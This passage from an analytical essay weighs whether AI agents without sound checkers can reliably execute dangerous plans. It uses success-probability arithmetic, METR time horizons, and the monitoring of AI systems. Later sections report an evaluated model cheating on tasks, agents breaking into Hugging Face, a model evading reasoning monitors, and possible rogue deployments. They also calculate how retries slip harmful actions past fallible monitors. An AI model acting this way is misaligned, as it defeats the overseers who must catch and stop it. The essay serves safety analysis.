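To distinguish them, researchers would have to measure the verifier's false positive and false negative rates on familiar and unfamiliar problems of equal difficulty. The familiar problems could be ones that appeared before the verifier's training data ends, and the unfamiliar ones afterwards. A model's own solve rate is a poor measure of difficulty, since problems it saw in training will look easier. Researchers could instead match the two sets using the solve rate of an older model whose training data ends before either set appeared. The same model should write all the proofs, because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Experts or Lean would then label a random sample of the proofs, including those that the verifier rejected.

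If the verifier's two error rates are the same on both sets, its low precision on open problems comes from their difficulty and low solve rates. If it accepts a larger share of wrong proofs on the unfamiliar set, novelty is making it less reliable.

Withholding training data would be an even cleaner test. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from a weather model's training data and tested the model on strong cyclones. Researchers could likewise train two small verifiers, one of them without any topology proofs, and test both on the same topology proofs, so the difficulty would be the same for both. This is hardly practical for the largest models, which learn from most of the available mathematical literature.

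Either experiment needs more labelled proofs than these benchmarks contain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 invalid proofs in each group, and FirstProof-Eval has 59.

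## Whether high-stakes plans need guarantees

If AI systems become less reliable when nothing exact checks their work, they might also be worse at carrying out dangerous plans. The sceptical argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models plan reliably only if a sound external checker tests their plans.
2. Training on a checker's verdicts builds an approximation of the checker into the model's weights, and the approximation isn't sound.
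3. Dangerous plans are new, long and hard to retry.
4. Therefore, training doesn't produce a planner that can dependably carry out dangerous plans.

Kambhampati and colleagues published the claim about external checkers in their paper on the LLM-Modulo framework. The claim about training goes back to Kambhampati, who compared fine-tuning on solved planning problems to turning slow, deliberate thought into fast, automatic thought. The description of dangerous plans and the conclusion are reconstructions. Kambhampati comes closest to them in a joking footnote. After GPT-4 did badly on planning problems with disguised names, he suggested that people could stop a rogue GPT-4 by giving it a simple planning problem.

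Kambhampati and colleagues worried about the rush to build agents from language models. They warned that acting without being able to plan would have unpleasant consequences, and didn't present bad planning as a protection.

### Usually right or guaranteed right

A planner can be reliable because it is usually right, or because something guarantees that every plan it returns is correct. Kambhampati and colleagues are mainly concerned with the guarantee. But a planner that succeeds 99% of the time without one would still be very useful to someone with harmful aims. Their argument is reassuring only if models without a checker fail often.

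Gemini 3.1 Pro already does about as well as the best classical planners on standard planning problems. Training loses the checker's soundness, but it can greatly raise the share of plans that work.

Kambhampati and colleagues also explain why many early claims about language models' planning were too generous. A model can list sensible steps for a wedding, but an executable plan must also account for how those steps interfere with each other. The hall might be free only on a day when the caterer isn't. When the group removed such interactions from their test problems, the models' plans improved. So the length of a high-stakes plan may matter less than how much its steps depend on each other.

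### A hundred steps without a mistake

If each of a plan's n steps succeeds independently with probability q, and a single failure ruins the plan, the plan succeeds with probability q^n.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step plan succeeds only 37% of the time. This supports the sceptic, but the table also shows that reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step raises the plan's success rate to 90%.

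An agent can get the same benefit by noticing its mistakes. Let d be the share of failed steps that it notices, and suppose it can undo and repeat those steps. The probability that it eventually gets a step right is

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − d))

With q = 0.99 and d = 0.9, this is 99.9%, so the 100-step plan again succeeds about 90% of the time. The agent's checking is far from sound, since it misses one failure in ten, but it removes most of the risk. The benefit shrinks if some steps can't be undone. The plan succeeds 83% of the time if 10 of the 100 steps are irreversible, and 58% if 50 are.

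### Trying the whole plan again

If a plan has a 30% chance of success and an agent tries it five times, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. This assumes the attempts are independent, which they often are not.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, its average success rate on one attempt is 50%. If every task had that success rate, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Here the figure is only 66%, because more attempts don't help with tasks the model can't do.

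The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in April 2026 that a model had completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May it reported 6 of 10 on the same task. The 95% confidence intervals are 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, so chance could explain the rise. Both sets of attempts included successes and failures, so success was neither impossible nor certain, and retrying would help on that network. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would be 83% and 99%, respectively.

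A researcher can restart a simulation after each failure, so we can't infer from the counts how often an attacker would get a second try at a real target.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. It fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the agent should succeed 80% of the time.

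On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. METR researcher David Rein explains what the 50% figure means in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives newer estimates from METR's May 2026 report.

| Models | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
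| Best public models, February to March 2026 | about 12 h | about 1.5 h |
| AI companies' best internal models, same period | 16 h or more | 3 to 4 h |

The estimates for public models are rough, with ranges of 5 to 61 hours at 50% success and 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes at 80%.

If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured 80% horizon is less than a third as long as predicted. Failures are therefore not spread evenly over the steps of every task, which fits the finding that the model nearly always fails some tasks. The multiplication in the previous table can underestimate the chance of success for a long plan made of familiar parts and overestimate it for a short plan that includes a step the model can't do.

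Neither horizon is close to the reliability people expect of a plan that must work the first time. Extending the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that estimate is unreliable because it lies far outside the data. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

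The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons doesn't seem to close as models improve, but it doesn't hold them back for long. METR found that the two horizons grow at similar rates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If the 50% horizon is eight times the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon after three doublings, or about 11 months at that rate.

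### Success outside the test suite

These horizons come from tasks with clear goals that a program can score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

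In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's tests are 41 and 33 times longer. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times human testers who don't know the project beforehand, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster.

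Automatic scoring can also overstate success. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup, and the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. These findings weaken the case that models can do long tasks as intended, but they are less reassuring about dangerous plans, because an agent that gets around a test's rules has still found a way to reach its goal.

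The newest measurements partly support the sceptic, because performance on long, messy tasks remains much less dependable than the headline horizons suggest. But OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on planning without proofs.

### Why a planner may not need a proof

An agent doesn't have to predict what every action will do, because it can act and look at the result. If it runs a program and the program crashes, it can change the rest of its plan. An exact simulator is valuable because it predicts the next state correctly, and in this respect the real world is better than any simulator. Much everyday computer work lets an agent recover from its mistakes, and Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that language models do better in such forgiving environments.

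An agent can also use exact tools, since a checker still exists after a model has been trained on its verdicts. An agent with a computer can run a compiler, a classical planner or a proof kernel whenever it needs one, and it may even be able to write the checker. Working on travel planning, Kambhampati and colleagues found that language models could write programs that checked hard constraints such as a budget. With light supervision, a model could also list the types of check a travel plan needed. The group's remedy for unreliable planning, which greatly raised o1-preview's success rate on large Blocksworld problems, is therefore available to a harmful agent too.

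People rarely have proof that their plans will work. Armies, companies and criminals act on incomplete information, and some succeed in doing great harm. Even careful organisations can't certify a whole plan. Kambhampati and colleagues describe how NASA plans missions with human and automated critics, each of which can at best report no objection. Space missions can go ahead on that basis, so a harmful plan doesn't need a guarantee either.

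Many plans have never had an exact checker. The Blocksworld validator works because a few rules completely describe the environment, but no comparable program can check whether a rumour will spread or a negotiator will accept an offer. Using a network to judge such plans loses no soundness, and the useful comparison is between the network's judgement and a person's.

So far that comparison favours people on some tasks. Reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and it is harder to apply where success is unclear or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at grading philosophical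 arguments. A sceptic can therefore accept that social plans never had an exact checker, but argue that this also makes it harder to train models to judge them.

That disadvantage may not last. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while a year ago every model was clearly below it. METR has only a few tests of this kind, so it's hard to predict how quickly models will improve.

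### Irreversible steps and opponents who react

The sceptic's best response is that dangerous plans often involve steps that can't be undone, so discovering a mistake after acting doesn't save the plan. Checking each step in advance would help, but an exact tool depends on an accurate description of the situation. A classical planner can't find a valid route through an organisation if the agent has wrong information about how that organisation works.

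Failures can also expose the plan. Suppose an attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and each failure has some chance of alerting people who then stop all further attempts.

| Chance that a failure ends the attempts | Chance of success within five attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

Even if nobody stops the agent, opponents can react. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five attempts succeed at least once 83% of the time. If opponents improve their defences after each failure and halve the next attempt's chance, that falls to 48%. The agent also learns from its failures, so its chances could rise instead if it learns faster than its opponents.

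An agent might be able to test a plan before carrying it out. If the plan involves a public program, the agent can copy the program exactly and test the plan on the copy as often as it likes, without anyone noticing. It can't exactly copy a government or a crowd. It could test the plan on a learned simulator instead, but as described earlier, a planner tends to choose plans whose success depends on the simulator's mistakes.

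This response makes the argument plausible for one class of plans, those that are long, must stay secret and contain many irreversible steps. But many harmful plans aren't new, because they reuse methods that have worked before. Others can fail repeatedly without serious consequences, and a thousand independent attempts that each have a 1% chance of success will produce ten successes on average. A capable planner may also avoid plans that depend on a single irreversible step. Whether learned planning gets worse on new problems is unsettled, because the evidence from mathematics doesn't yet show whether novelty or difficulty is responsible.

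### Harm from plans that fail

A plan can do harm without reaching its goal. An agent that tries to take over a company's computers and fails may still destroy data or shut down a service people rely on. Lower reliability can therefore change the kind of harm without preventing it. A plan that fails halfway may also have effects that nobody, including the agent, anticipated.

There is already some evidence that imperfect agents have acted harmfully. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI reports that its safety and alignment research effort grew faster after the incident. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs without people knowing.

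### Defences that rest on learned checkers

The loss of soundness also affects protections against dangerous AI systems. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests and use other networks to monitor for signs of misuse or sabotage. Like any learned verifier, these monitors can have a low error rate in tests and still miss something new.

Suppose a monitor has an independent 99% chance of catching each harmful action. If an agent takes 100 of them, the probability that at least one gets past is 63%. The same calculation gave a plan of 100 steps a 37% chance of success. If the first alarm shuts the agent down, however, the agent has only a 1% chance of getting any harmful action past the monitor. A fallible monitor can thus be quite effective against an agent that people can switch off, but it is much less effective against people who open a new account each time the company blocks them.

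Both calculations assume the monitor's error rate stays the same, which may be optimistic if the system it monitors keeps improving. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. OpenAI also found that the new models were easier to persuade to answer dangerous requests, and adjusted them. Zvi expects monitoring of written reasoning to lose most of its value where it matters most, but thinks monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts.

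An attacker needs only one plan that works, while a defender who wants a guarantee has to rule out every harmful plan. Losing soundness is therefore usually a bigger problem for the defender. Anyone reassured that learned planners are unreliable should be at least as worried that learned monitors are unreliable too.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to give the defender an exact checker. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that high-stakes AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Their framework has three parts:

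- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

Blocksworld planning is a small-scale example, in which the action descriptions are the world model, the goal is the specification, and VAL is the verifier. The guarantee in the larger framework could be probabilistic, for example that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below one in a million. A guarantee of this kind can account for uncertainty about the world.

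The main argument for the framework is that a proof covers every situation the world model describes, while tests cover only some. Using a proof also doesn't require anyone to trust the AI system, which could help write the proof, as with Lean. People would still have to review the specification and the world model.

The usual objection to such a proof is that it applies only to a model of the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs can cover at best rough approximations of the physical world, that the threats people fear most are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Weather forecasting suggests that these limits are serious, since ECMWF's physical ensemble missed many heat records even though physicists know the main equations.

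A world model can allow a range of outcomes instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the proof can show that all of them are acceptable. A wider range is more likely to include what really happens, but it makes safety harder to prove. Julian and Kochenderfer ran into this trade-off with their collision-avoidance networks, which they could prove safe only within certain limits on the aircraft's movement. When a plan involves people, the range of possible reactions may be so wide that no useful plan can be proved safe.

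A specification that forbids all harm to people would need a formal definition of harm, which is difficult to write, and an agent could satisfy a flawed definition while doing something terrible. Narrower specifications are more realistic, especially for computer systems, whose designers write many of the rules themselves. For example, engineers could try to prove that an agent's software can't open a network connection without permission. Such a proof would rule out many dangerous plans, but it wouldn't cover faulty hardware or an agent that persuades someone to grant the permission.
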